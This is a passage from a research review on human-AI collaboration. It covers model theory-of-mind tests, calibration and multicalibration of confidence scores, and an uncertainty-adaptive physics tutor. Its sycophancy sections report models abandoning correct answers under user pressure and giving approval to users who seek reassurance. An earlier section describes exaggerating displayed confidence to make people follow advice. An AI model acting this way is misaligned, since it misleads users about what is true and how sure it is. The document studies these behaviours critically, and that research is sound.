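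Much of Claude's difficulty seems to have been with the scheduling itself. On a subset of 335 cases, it found the best schedule in 232 when working from the story and in 283 when the researchers gave it the correct beliefs in symbolic form. The 52 cases it still failed with the correct beliefs can't have come from misjudging what anyone believed.

The schedules are also a weak test of whether a model used the other person's perspective. In 466 of 485 cases, the best schedule for the real calendars was also the best given what the person knew, so a model could have ignored the person's beliefs and still scored 96%. In the 19 cases where the two schedules differed, Gemini got all 19 right, Qwen3.5-27B got 13, and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each. These few cases are better evidence, and they suggest that even strong models differ a lot in how well they act on another person's false belief.

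In the household task, two characters moved objects around a home and saw different things. The models had to say where each character thought the objects were. The models also directed the characters through whole tasks, with and without being given the characters' correct beliefs.

| Household task | Beliefs right | Tasks completed | Tasks completed when given beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49% | 5 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
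| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63% | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 38 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 37 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

When given the correct beliefs and asked where a character would go to fetch an object, all six models were right at least 99% of the time. This didn't ensure that they could complete a whole task. Qwen3.5-9B explored at length and gave neither character a job in 35 of the 40 tasks, whether or not it had the correct beliefs. Claude completed nearly every task despite getting 29% of the beliefs wrong.

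Many of Claude's errors involved characters who didn't know where an object was. Claude recognised this ignorance only 48% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 100% for Gemini. This result is the closest the experiment comes to measuring whether a model notices that someone is unsure. The experiment doesn't test degrees of confidence, because each character either has a definite belief about an object's location or has none. The researchers ran each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

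### Feeling understood by a partner

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether theory of mind helps an agent work with real people. In a game based on *Overcooked*, 68 people each worked with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. Each pair shared a kitchen and had to fill burger orders before time ran out. At regular intervals, one version of the agent wrote a short description of the player's habits and used it to plan. The other version left out this step. Everyone played three games with each version, without knowing which was which.

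The extra step made no significant difference to the teams' best scores. Among players who couldn't exchange messages with the agent, the average was 181 with the step and 177 without it. Among those who could send and receive messages, the averages were 165 with it and 164 without. People did agree more strongly that the agent understood them when it used the step, but the effect was small, at about a third of a standard deviation. So a person's sense of being understood is poor evidence that the agent's picture of them is helping the team.

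The step had looked more useful in an earlier trial with a computer-controlled partner, where the agent averaged 136 points with the step and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues call that improvement significant, but each average comes from only ten games and the scores varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

Two-way messaging produced the lowest scores of the four arrangements, and no messaging produced the highest. Most players who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, and they said that messaging got in the way of cooking. Both partners could see the whole kitchen, so they could learn more easily by watching each other than by messaging. The players could also send only fixed messages, such as a request for an ingredient, and none of these let them say how sure they were. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent benefits from modelling a person's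 habits and plans, but it provides little evidence about modelling their confidence.

### Weak cues, poor labels or weak models

The conversation study has the lowest scores but is the hardest to interpret. A model could score poorly because the conversation contains little evidence of the speaker's state of mind, because the ratings measure it poorly, or because the model misses evidence that is there.

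The ratings are a problem because they are self-reports, which are often unreliable, and because they measure how much someone liked a partner or a deal. A negotiator who is completely sure that a deal was mediocre counts as having a low probability of being satisfied. The models did best on the booking conversations, where crowd workers rated other people's conversations. This may be partly because an outside reader's judgement should be easier to predict from the text than a speaker's private feelings. If so, the 7% partly measures how well a model can predict another reader's judgement.

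But random error in the ratings can't plausibly explain such low scores by itself. If half the variation in the ratings were random, a perfect reader could still reach an R² of 50%. Random error would have to make up 93% of the variation to limit a perfect reader to 7%.

Weak cues are probably part of the explanation, at least for the video calls. People's guesses about how much their partners liked them had an R² of only 2.7%, even though they took part in the whole conversation. The models read less than half of an average conversation. Strangers are usually polite to each other whatever they feel, and negotiators have a reason to hide how pleased they are.

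Models can do much better when the situation provides more evidence. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) gave models and 52 people instructions that were sometimes incomplete or ambiguous, in a small world of keys, doors and gems. For example, a simulated partner walks up to a red door and asks for the red key, but a yellow door also blocks the way to the gem, so a helpful agent brings both keys. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as the people did. The comparison favours the models, which had seven worked examples while the people had two. The task was also to infer a goal rather than a level of confidence. Still, GPT-4o was one of the models that could barely predict how strangers felt about each other, which suggests that a large part of the problem was how little evidence those conversations provided.

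The trivia statements about Peru and other subjects show a fault in the models most clearly. The speaker expressed doubt explicitly, and the standard for interpreting it came from 94 people who had no opinion on the statements they judged. The models had all the evidence they needed, but their own knowledge changed how they interpreted the speaker's doubt.

To find out what limits a model in real work, researchers could have users privately record a probability before describing a problem, then ask both people and models to estimate it from the description. If people did well and the models didn't, the models would be missing something in the description that people can use. If both did badly, privately asking the users again later would help show whether their probabilities were too unstable for anyone to predict.

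## Why a calibrated model can still be hard to use

In several experiments, showing people accurate confidence scores did little or nothing to improve their decisions. In principle, a perfectly calibrated model should be easy to work with, because a person could accept its answers when its confidence is high and use their own judgement when it is low.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy gave 72 people the same kind of income-guessing task that Li and colleagues used. For each of 40 profiles, people made their own guess and then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. Some of them also saw how often the model was right on similar profiles, such as eight times out of ten. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

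People used the scores sensibly. Without them, they took the model's guess about equally often whatever its confidence. With them, they took it much more often when its confidence was above 80%. Yet their final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because people and the model struggled with the same profiles. People were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and people did worse than the model at every level of its confidence. A low score therefore warned people away from a guess that was still, on average, better than theirs. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the model already. (Each combination of conditions had only nine people, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.)

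Inaccurate confidence scores can even work better than accurate ones. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. After seeing it, people changed their response only about half the time.

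The researchers used these responses to build a simulation of how people react to advice. They then searched for the distortion of the advice that would most improve the simulated people's final answers. The distortion applies to the log-odds of the answer the advice favours, ln(p / (1 − p)):

displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a confidence of 60% would appear as 80%. The advice still favours the same answer, and the ranking of advice by confidence stays the same.

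In new experiments, people who saw the exaggerated advice improved more than people who saw the original. Among British participants, for instance, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. This was probably because the advice was much more accurate than they were. On paintings it was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people alone, so almost anything that made people follow it more often would have helped. Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't ready for practical use.

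Other experiments suggest that calibration matters less than one might expect. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, found that calibration alone was not enough to align people's decisions with a model's predictions. Decisions followed the predictions more closely once the researchers also adjusted the scores for people's tendency to misjudge probabilities.

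Some of these disappointments could be due to poor discrimination, meaning that a model's confidence is much the same for right and wrong answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports this pattern on some datasets. Others could arise because people misjudge probabilities. But Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, identified a problem that would remain even if people understood the probabilities perfectly.

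### When the two confidences conflict

Suppose a programmer and a model are each judging whether a bug is in the login function. Each gives their confidence that it is, so 0.4 means 60% confidence that the bug is elsewhere. The programmer forms a view, sees the model's number, and then answers yes or no.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person's trust rises with both their own confidence and the model's. A programmer who would say yes at certain confidence levels would also say yes if either or both were higher. Such a policy is called monotone. Requiring a policy to be monotone can rule out the best decisions, even though the requirement seems like common sense.

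Here is an invented example with four equally likely cases. The table shows the true probability that the bug is in the login function.

| | Programmer's confidence is low | Programmer's confidence is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Model gives 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.52 | |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because the bug is in the login function 60% of the time when the model gives a probability of 0.6 and 40% of the time when it gives 0.4. The programmer's confidence is also informative, but only weakly, since the bug is there slightly more often when the programmer's confidence is high.

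To be right as often as possible, the programmer should say yes whenever the true probability is above 0.5. That policy is right 68% of the time:

(0.76 + 0.56 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.68

But this policy requires some odd behaviour. When the model gives 0.6, the programmer should say yes if they are doubtful and no if they are confident. A confident programmer should also say yes when the model gives 0.4 but no when it gives 0.6. Few people would think of doing this, and the policy isn't monotone. The next table compares it with every monotone policy.

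| Policy | Right |
|---|---|
| Say yes only if the model gives 0.6 and the programmer is confident | 47% |
| Always say yes, or always say no | 50% |
| Follow the programmer | 52% |
| Follow the model | 60% |
| Say no only if the model gives 0.4 and the programmer's confidence is low | 65% |
| Best policy (not monotone) | 68% |

A programmer whose trust rises with both confidences can therefore do no better than 65%, however much experience they have.

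Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that there are infinitely many situations like this one. In each of them the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the true probability, but every monotone policy falls short of the best one. The proof needs only one reversal that crosses the point where the best decision changes. For plain accuracy that point is 0.5. More generally, let A be how much better it is to say yes than no when the bug is in the login function, and B how much better it is to say no than yes when it isn't. The best decision then changes at

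c = B / (A + B)

Suppose that, at one value of the model's confidence, the true probability is above c when the person is less confident and below c when they are more confident. A monotone policy must be at least as likely to say yes in the more confident case. Swapping how often it says yes in the two cases improves the result, but the new policy is no longer monotone. (If the two rates are equal, raising the one that is too low or lowering the one that is too high does the same.)

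A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. The theorem holds even when the model's number is the exact probability given all the information the model has, because the person's confidence may depend on information the model lacks. For example, the programmer might remember a recent change to the server. The theorem shows only that such situations exist, not how common they are or how large the loss is. In the example, the loss is three percentage points.

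Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved a related result in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They considered fixed rules for combining calibrated probabilities into a yes or no, such as averaging them or going with the more confident partner. Any such rule will sometimes be less accurate than the worse of the two partners, unless it essentially always follows the same partner, switching only when the other is completely certain.

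Calibration is an average over all of a partner's predictions, so someone who is right on 95% of the predictions they make with 95% confidence may be right much less often on the ones where their partner disagrees. Combining the two partners' predictions safely requires knowing how their errors are related. Peng and colleagues say this problem can be avoided if the errors are independent, or if there is data on how the two partners' predictions jointly relate to the outcomes.

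### Confidence alignment and multicalibration

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a property that removes the conflict. Confidence alignment means that the true probability of an outcome never falls when the model's confidence, the person's confidence or both rise. The maximum alignment error measures the worst violation:

maximum alignment error = the largest value of P(outcome | a, h) − P(outcome | a′, h′), where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

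Here a and a′ are levels of the model's confidence, and h and h′ are levels of the person's. In the programmer's case, the worst violation is the fall from 0.76 to 0.44 when the model gives 0.6, so the error is 0.32. An error of 0 means perfect alignment.

With perfect alignment, at least one of the best policies is monotone. With a small alignment error, some monotone policy comes close to the best. If the only goal is to be right as often as possible, the formula gives a loss of at most 2.5 times the alignment error. This limit can be very loose. In the example it is 80 percentage points, while the real loss is three. Some violations of alignment cause no loss. For example, if the true probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85 as the person becomes more confident, the best answer is yes in both cases.

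One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which means making the model calibrated within each of several groups as well as overall. Computer scientists introduced it to make predictions fairer to different groups of people. Here the groups are levels of the person's own confidence. For every level h and every number b that the model reports,

P(outcome | model's confidence = b, person's confidence = h) = b

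In the example, a doubtful programmer would see 0.76 instead of 0.6, and 0.20 instead of 0.4. A confident programmer would see 0.44 instead of 0.6, and 0.60 instead of 0.4. If both said yes whenever the number was above 0.5 and no otherwise, the doubtful programmer would be right 78% of the time and the confident one 58%, for an average of 68%.

To make this correction, a developer needs past cases that record the person's confidence, the model's confidence and whether the outcome occurred. The developer groups the cases by the person's confidence, sorts each group by the model's confidence and divides it into bins of equal size. The number shown for similar future cases is the share of cases in the bin where the outcome occurred.

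Vodrahalli and colleagues' distortion could not have done this, because it keeps the model's confidence levels in the same order. The confident programmer needs that order reversed, with the model's 0.6 becoming 0.44 and its 0.4 becoming 0.60. Multicalibration also keeps the numbers accurate, so 0.44 is the real probability given both the model's evidence and the programmer's confidence.

But the new number already includes the programmer's confidence, so the programmer should not count it again. A confident programmer who sees 0.44 and thinks "but I'm fairly sure" might still say yes, which would be right 44% of the time, while saying no would be right 56% of the time. Alignment guarantees that a good monotone policy exists, but people still have to find and use it.

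### A card game with adjustable alignment

To see whether alignment matters in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first analysed 15,063 judgements that 471 people had made on the same four kinds of task as in the exaggeration experiment. The higher the model's confidence, the more people raised their own, however confident they had been at first. This supports the assumption that people's trust is monotone. The cities task had the best alignment and was the only one where people with advice outperformed the model alone.

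The other tasks fit the theory less well. The income task had by far the worst alignment, with a maximum error of 0.298, but people with advice separated the two outcomes almost as well as the model did (an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.800). The painting task had a maximum error of only 0.058, yet people fell further behind the model (0.820, compared with 0.867). The four tasks differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of alignment. The researchers made a similar point and called for an experiment within a single task.

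In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. Players gave their confidence that it would be red, saw the model's confidence and could then change their guess. They gained a point, worth 12 pence, for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer.

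The researchers made the model calibrated by design. For each confidence level, one pile had slightly more red cards than the model's confidence implied and another had slightly fewer. They changed the alignment by biasing which cards players saw. In one group, the sample was biased towards the model's confidence. When the pile had fewer red cards than the model's confidence implied, the computer showed players disproportionately many red cards, so they became more confident in red just when red was less likely. A second group saw samples biased the other way, and a third saw unbiased samples.

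A fourth group saw cards biased towards the model's number, but the model's confidence was multicalibrated to the player's. The table shows the errors Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured in each group.

| Cards shown to players | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the model's number | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the model's number | 0.20 | 0.036 |
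| Biased towards it, with multicalibration | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Alignment and calibration clearly differ here. Among the three groups without multicalibration, the one with the worst alignment had the best calibration.

The researchers counted a guess as right if it matched the more common colour in the pile, which is the best possible guess. Players in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong first guess, but one or two points less likely to keep a right one.

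Alignment probably doesn't account for all of those 15 points, because the groups also saw different cards. A player whose cards were biased towards the model's number would often make the same mistake as the model, so the model couldn't correct it. The researchers found that players and the model disagreed less often in this group. They also calculated that the best monotone policy would have done almost equally well in each group. The theorem's limit therefore can't explain most of the gap between the groups, and players must have been falling short of what a monotone policy allowed.

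The test of multicalibration is cleaner, because both groups saw cards biased in the same way. Multicalibration improved final guesses by about two percentage points both when the first guess had been right, where the evidence was strong, and when it had been wrong, where the evidence was weak. The correction still left an alignment error of 0.12, so the researchers expect a larger gain from more data or finer bins.

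Even this modest gain took a lot of data. Of the 703 people, 302 played only to supply cases for the correction. After exclusions, that left about 6,200 rounds from which to estimate 20 numbers, five for each of four levels of the player's confidence. The researchers also knew the exact share of red cards in every pile, so they could average those shares. But a developer would usually know only whether each bug had been in the login function, and would need more cases to get equally reliable numbers.

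### Learning when to trust the model

Players had only 24 rounds to learn how to use the model's confidence. Alignment might matter more over a longer collaboration if it makes a good policy easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, May 2026) gives a mathematical argument that alignment does make learning easier.

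They measured learning by regret, which is the total value a learner loses over T decisions compared with using the best policy from the start. Let n be the number of confidence levels the person uses and m the number the model uses. Without alignment, whatever method the learner follows, there is some situation where regret grows at least as fast as

√(n × m × T)

With perfect alignment, the researchers give a method whose regret grows no faster than

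√(n × T × log T)

Without alignment, a learner may have to work out the right decision separately for every combination of the two confidences, which makes 52 combinations if the player has four levels and the model has 13. Alignment reduces this to one cut-off for each of the player's levels, such as "when I'm unsure, say red if the model is above 60%", however many levels the model uses. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how the difficulty grows but not how many decisions a real person would need.

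Corvelo Benz and colleagues also tested learning programs on recorded decisions from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Programs that looked for cut-offs had lower regret than one that treated every combination separately, except on the income task. They did well even with the least-aligned group of card players, because cut-offs only require the true probability to rise with the model's confidence at each level of the person's confidence. The tests therefore support the value of this weaker condition more than that of full alignment. Since the learners were programs, the tests don't show that people would learn faster.

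The programmer's case fails even the weaker condition. When the programmer is confident, the true probability falls from 0.60 to 0.44 as the model's number rises, so no cut-off gives the right answer in both cases. Someone who looked only for cut-offs would settle on the 65% policy and miss the 68% that they could eventually reach by treating the four combinations separately, although that would take longer to learn.

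The theory also assumes that learners find out the right answer whatever they decide. This is true for a card player, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it.

### The cost of fitting the number to the reader

Multicalibration requires the system to know how confident the person is before it shows its own number. In the card game, players answered a direct question about their confidence in every round. At work, asking would interrupt people before each piece of advice. The system could instead estimate their confidence from their wording, but that would introduce new errors. For example, if it put a doubtful programmer in the confident group, it would show 0.44 when the right number was 0.76.

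The correction can also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence drifted towards the AI's as they worked with it. A person who used to say "70%" when they were right 60% of the time may start saying "80%" for the same kinds of cases. The old correction would then put those cases in the wrong group, so the developer would have to keep collecting data and updating the correction.

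Another drawback is that the model's number now depends on who is reading it. Two programmers could look at the same bug with the same model, and one would see 76% while the other saw 44%. Both numbers would be right given each programmer's confidence, but the programmers could easily think the model had contradicted itself. A manager who later read "44%" in a log would also need to know whose confidence had gone into it.

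The best way to adjust a model's probabilities can also depend on the purpose. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a type that can indicate cancer. They practised with a model that was 94% accurate. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its answers. When the novices later worked without the model, only the group that had seen the original probabilities had become better calibrated. They seem to have learned to be less confident in general, because they improved no more than the other groups at telling the cells apart.

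Overstated confidence therefore helped people make better decisions while they had the advice, but understated confidence helped them judge their own certainty once it was gone, so no single number could do both. The paper recommends disclosing any adjustment made for the reader and keeping the model's calibrated probability available alongside it. The same approach seems sensible for multicalibration. A display could show the model's usual figure next to how often the answer has been right when people were as confident as this reader.

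A program could instead combine the two views or decide whose answer to use, but Nalisnick and colleagues show that this has limits too. If the person gives only an answer, combining it with the model's prediction can't recover how sure they were. To choose between the two partners, a program must identify where each is better, which is harder when the person relies on information the program can't observe.

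But choosing between partners can require much less information. In the programmer's case, suppose the system uses the model's answer when the model's confidence is 0.6 and the programmer's answer when it is 0.4. The model is right 60% of the time in the first case and the programmer 70% in the second, for an average of 65%. That matches the best monotone policy and requires only the programmer's past record. Asking for the programmer's confidence every time would raise accuracy to 68%. The extra three points might justify the effort in a hospital that makes the same kind of diagnosis thousands of times and soon learns whether it was right. A programmer who faces a new kind of bug each week would rarely produce enough similar cases to estimate the correction.

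## Whether a model should estimate and use its user's confidence

Language models already respond to how sure their users sound, whether or not anyone designed them to. A programmer who writes "I'm certain it's the login function" may get a different answer from one who writes "it might be the login function", even if neither gives a reason. Responding to confidence can be sensible, because a confident person may know something the model doesn't. It can also be sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Whether models should deliberately estimate users' confidence depends partly on how well they handle the signs of confidence they already receive.

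### Switching answers when someone suggests another

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain a model was before anyone challenged it, so that they could separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. They tested GPT-5.4 and six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business. They asked GPT-5.4 each question 50 times and the other models 100 times, then measured the entropy of each model's answers to each question. They called a model certain about a question when it gave the same answer every time.

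The model then chose from four options, one of them correct. Whatever it chose, the researchers offered it a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked it to choose between that option and its first answer. The table shows how often models switched to the new option.

| Questions | Seven models, certain | Seven models, uncertain | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
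| Diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Models yielded to the user more often when they were uncertain, as a reasonable partner would. Guo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated sycophancy by counting these cases. But leaving out the uncertain questions lowers the average switching rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points, for example from 31.3% to 29.0% on diagnosis.

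The researchers call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy", but that label seems too strong for this test. The message began "Consider this alternative option" and expressed no opinion for the model to agree with. The model may have taken it as a hint that its first answer was wrong. Models also switched more often when the new option was a wrong answer they had often chosen themselves, which suggests that they were partly evaluating the option itself.

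In a second test, the researchers kept the question and the new option the same but changed who supported the option. Models generally switched more after "I believe the correct answer is" than after the neutral message, and more again when the message attributed the option to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. On the economics questions, the experts' support made Mistral and Qwen models switch more even when the models were certain. It affected GPT-5.4 mainly when the model was uncertain, which is when deferring to an expert makes most sense.

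### "I am very sure" and "I am not very sure"

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, varied the user's stated confidence. They gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions, first alone and then with a claimed answer that was either right or wrong. They worded the claim in 21 ways, including "I am very sure that the answer is X" and "I am not very sure that the answer is X".

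Stated confidence was one of the three wording features that mattered most. The unsure version was the least persuasive of all 21, whether the claim was right or wrong. That may be partly because "I am not very sure that the answer is X" can mean that the speaker doubts X rather than leans towards it.

The other two influential features were who held the opinion and whether the user presented it as shared with the model. Wrong claims beginning "We think" cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%, though the researchers note that this wording may have turned the task into continuing a script. Those beginning "An expert in this area said" cut it by 16 points. But whether users called themselves experts, experts in something else or non-experts changed accuracy by at most two points. The persuasive experts in the study by Guo and colleagues were also third parties, so the two results are more consistent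 than they first appear.

Following a user's claim can improve a model's answers as well as spoil them. Averaged over the nine topics in the study, a wrong claim spoiled 19.5% of the answers a model had first got right, while a right claim corrected 52.8% of those it had first got wrong. (A few answers moved the other way. Right claims spoiled 4.5% of right answers, and wrong claims were followed by a correction to 9.6% of wrong ones.)

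These rates give a rough idea of when listening to users makes a model more accurate. A model that is right 57% of the time alone improves if its users are right more than about 26% of the time. If a model that was right 90% of the time reacted in the same way, its users would have to be right about 93% of the time for it to improve. The calculation assumes that users and models make their mistakes independently, but they probably find many of the same questions hard. It also overstates the problem for strong models, because the larger models in the study resisted wrong claims better.

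### Measuring the effect of a user's certainty

On a question with no agreed answer, researchers can't count how often a user's opinion makes a model wrong. They can still ask whether the model would have answered differently if the same user had leaned the other way. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned this counterfactual into a score. For yes-or-no questions it is

S = log₁₀ [P(yes | user leans yes) / P(yes | user leans no)]

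Adding a tiny constant to both probabilities avoids division by zero. If a model says yes to 80% of questions when the user leans yes and 20% when the user leans no, S is log₁₀(0.8/0.2), or 0.60. A score of zero means the user's leaning made no difference, and a negative score means the model tended to go against it.

One study tested six models on 500 moral judgements about Reddit posts, 500 choices between two written answers, and 500 debate questions. Users expressed their opinions with varying certainty, using phrases such as "I think maybe", "I think probably" and "I'm certain". On the Reddit posts, Mistral Large 3's score for plain statements rose from 0.54 with "maybe" to 0.70 with "certain", so even a tentative opinion had most of the effect of a certain one. Scores generally rose with the user's certainty, but Claude Haiku 4.5 went against very certain users on the debate questions,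 with an average score of −0.35.

The same rise in percentage points produces a higher score when the starting rate is lower. A 40-point rise from 10% to 50% gives 0.70, but one from 50% to 90% gives only 0.26. The score is therefore better for comparing wordings within one model than for comparing models that initially say yes at different rates.

How the user expresses certainty can even reverse the effect. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on questions about 20 personal decisions, such as naming a cat or choosing a job offer. The models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 68% of the time and with "Luna is the better choice, right?" 41% of the time. Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more often with the tentative version. One explanation is that a user who adds "maybe?" is asking only whether Luna might be better, but a gap of about 21 points remained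 with a wording that made this reading less likely.

Yet "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points over the plain question, and in all but one model. The models that resisted "right?" were responding to the phrase and not to the user's commitment. (Agreeing with someone who has settled on a cat's name needn't be flattery, since the choice is theirs.)

Models may also respond to emotional cues that accompany a user's confidence. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open-weight models the same personal situations with different opening lines. Openings that asked for reassurance or showed distress often made the models more approving than a neutral opening did. A user who writes "please tell me I'm right" may be in doubt, but a model that answers with approval is responding to what the user wants to hear.

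### When a confident user should change a model's mind

Bhalla and Gligorić treat any change caused by the user's certainty as sycophancy, because a statement of certainty adds no facts or arguments. This is a fair assumption for their debate questions, where one line from a stranger is very weak evidence about the answer. It fails when confident people are right more often than unsure ones and the speaker has seen something the model hasn't.

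Bayes' rule shows how much a user's statement should count:

new odds = old odds × P(user says this | it is true) / P(user says this | it is false)

Suppose a bug must be in either the login function or the cache, and the user says "I'm sure it's the login function". The table uses invented figures for three users. The last two columns show what the model should believe after hearing this if it had previously thought there was a 20% or a 1% chance that the bug was in the login function.

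| User | Says it when it's the login function | Says it when it's the cache | Ratio | Starting from 20% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the code | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% | 11% |
| New to the project | 40% | 20% | 2 | 33% | 2% |
| Sounds sure of every guess | 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% | 1% |

All three users sound equally sure, but only the first should change which function the model examines first, and only if the model was unsure. If the model's 1% comes from a test showing that the login function works, even the confidence of the code's author shouldn't outweigh that test. A user who sincerely repeats what the model said earlier also has a ratio of 1.

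To estimate the ratio, the model needs some idea of the person's track record and where their confidence came from. The sycophancy experiments gave models almost none of this information. They show that models react to confidence, but not whether a model could learn to weigh a familiar partner's confidence correctly.

### A physics tutor that listened for doubt

A model can also use a user's doubt to decide how much to explain. Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman at the University of Pittsburgh tested this with ITSPOKE, a computer tutor that talked students through physics problems. The ordinary version gave extra explanation after a wrong answer and moved on after a right one. The adaptive version also gave the extra explanation after a right answer that sounded unsure, because the researchers reasoned that doubt, like error, shows that a student is stuck. When one student answered "gravity???",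 the tutor said "Right" and then explained why gravity was the only force acting.

In the first experiments, a hidden person listened to each answer and told the system whether the answer was right and whether the student sounded unsure. Later versions of the system judged both automatically, using the student's pitch, loudness, pauses and words, and the state of the conversation.

| Experiment | Who detected doubt | Students | Effect on learning |
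|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, 2006–07 | A person | 60 | No difference |
| Five problems, 2007 | A person | 81 | Higher with one of two adaptive versions |
| Five problems, 2008 | A program | 72 | Higher, but significant only for some students |
| Five problems, published 2014 | A program | 67 | No significant difference overall |

Forbes-Riley and Litman, in *Student Uncertainty*, suggest that the first trial was too short to show an effect. The 2007 experiment is the best evidence for the idea. *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) reports that responding to doubt significantly improved learning. Extra teaching alone can't easily explain the result, because one control group got extra help after wrong answers and after some right answers chosen at random. But *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content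 and System Automation on Affect Models* (Drummond and Litman, 2011) notes that only the simpler adaptive version worked, not the more complex one that varied its presentation according to how sure and how correct the student was.

To measure learning, the researchers divided each student's improvement by the most they could have improved:

learning gain = (second score − first score) / (100% − first score)

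In *Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2012), 19 students whose tutor responded to doubt detected by a human had an average gain of 0.65, on a scale where going from 50% to 80% is a gain of 0.60. In the 2007 experiment, 21 students whose tutor ignored doubt averaged 0.38. The difference is large, but the two groups came from separate experiments, and the researchers call the conclusion tenuous.

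The automatic version did less well. In 2008 it outperformed two versions that ignored doubt, but *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) reports that the difference was significant only for a subset of students. The paper identifies errors in detecting doubt as a major cause, because they meant students got extra help too rarely. When the program recognised doubt correctly and responded to it, students did better at that point in the session.

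*Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014) provides weaker evidence about responding to doubt in particular. It compared a tutor that ignored students' states with one that responded to disengagement, such as boredom, and one that responded to both disengagement and doubt. The average gains were 46.6%, 51.4% and 53.2% respectively. Responding to doubt as well as disengagement added 1.8 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

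Drummond and Litman show that automatic detection is hard partly because even a small change in the system can make old training data much less useful. They trained a detector on the 2007 sessions, in which a person listened to the students, and tested it on students who had used the automatic tutor. Its average success rate across unsure and other answers was 54.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding sessions from 19 users of the automatic tutor to the training data raised this to 68.3%.

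A current speech model could probably do better. But trained human listeners agreed only moderately about which ITSPOKE answers sounded unsure (a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so it isn't always clear which answers a model should label as unsure.

### What an estimate could be used for

Forbes-Riley and Litman make the strongest practical argument for estimating confidence, which is that it directs help to the people who need it. Results from the tutoring systems support this when a person detects the doubt, but they don't show that using an imperfect detector is better than helping everyone. *Student Uncertainty* describes an earlier tutoring system that used hedges, "um" and slow replies to detect doubt. Its extra responses improved learning when it gave them after every answer, but not significantly when it gave them only after detecting doubt.

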